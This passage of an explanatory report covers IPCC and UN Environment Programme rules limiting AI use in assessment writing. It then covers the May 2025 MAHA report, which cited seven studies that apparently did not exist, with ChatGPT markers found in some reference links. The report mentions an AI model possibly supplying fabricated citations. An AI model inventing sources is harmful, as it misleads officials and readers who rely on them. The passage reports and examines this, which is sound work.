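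The IPCC's rules for its forthcoming report on cities are stricter. In background material for a February 2026 workshop, the IPCC (2026) describes a guidance note under which the report's authors are not to use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data if they document and verify the results. Every chapter team must complete a declaration form, and support staff will check all submitted text for AI use.

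The same material treats confidence and likelihood ratings as matters for expert judgement, and raises the question of whether AI could shift judgement from subject experts to the people most comfortable with AI tools. The UN Environment Programme set a similar rule for its latest *Global Environment Outlook*, requiring contributors to draft all the text themselves. These bans keep models from writing the authors' conclusions, but they don't cover what happens after publication. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* notes that the IPCC still has to choose how to use AI to communicate the contents of its reports.

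None of these rules bind a ministry official, journalist or company that gives a published review to a chatbot. Many summaries of risk reviews are likely to come from these users, who will have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

### Faulty citations in the MAHA report

A US government report shows what can happen when nobody properly checks the sources. In May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of the causes of chronic disease in children. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not appear to exist. Some of the researchers named as authors confirmed they had not written the papers. The government replaced the report with corrected versions, and officials described the problems as citation and formatting errors.

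The *Washington Post* found that several web addresses in the references contained a marker that ChatGPT is known to leave in citations, so someone had probably used ChatGPT to find or format those references. The marker does not show who did so, whether a model also wrote any of the report's text, or whether every faulty citation came from one. Officials did not confirm that anyone had used AI. A faulty citation alone does not prove that someone did, because people also make citation errors without it.

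Some of the errors concerned real studies. NOTUS reported that the commission had cited a sleep study as evidence about children, although one of the study's authors said the participants were college students. This error widened the study's scope, and either a person or a model could have made it. Searching for each title would have exposed the papers that did not exist, but catching this error required opening the study and checking who took part.
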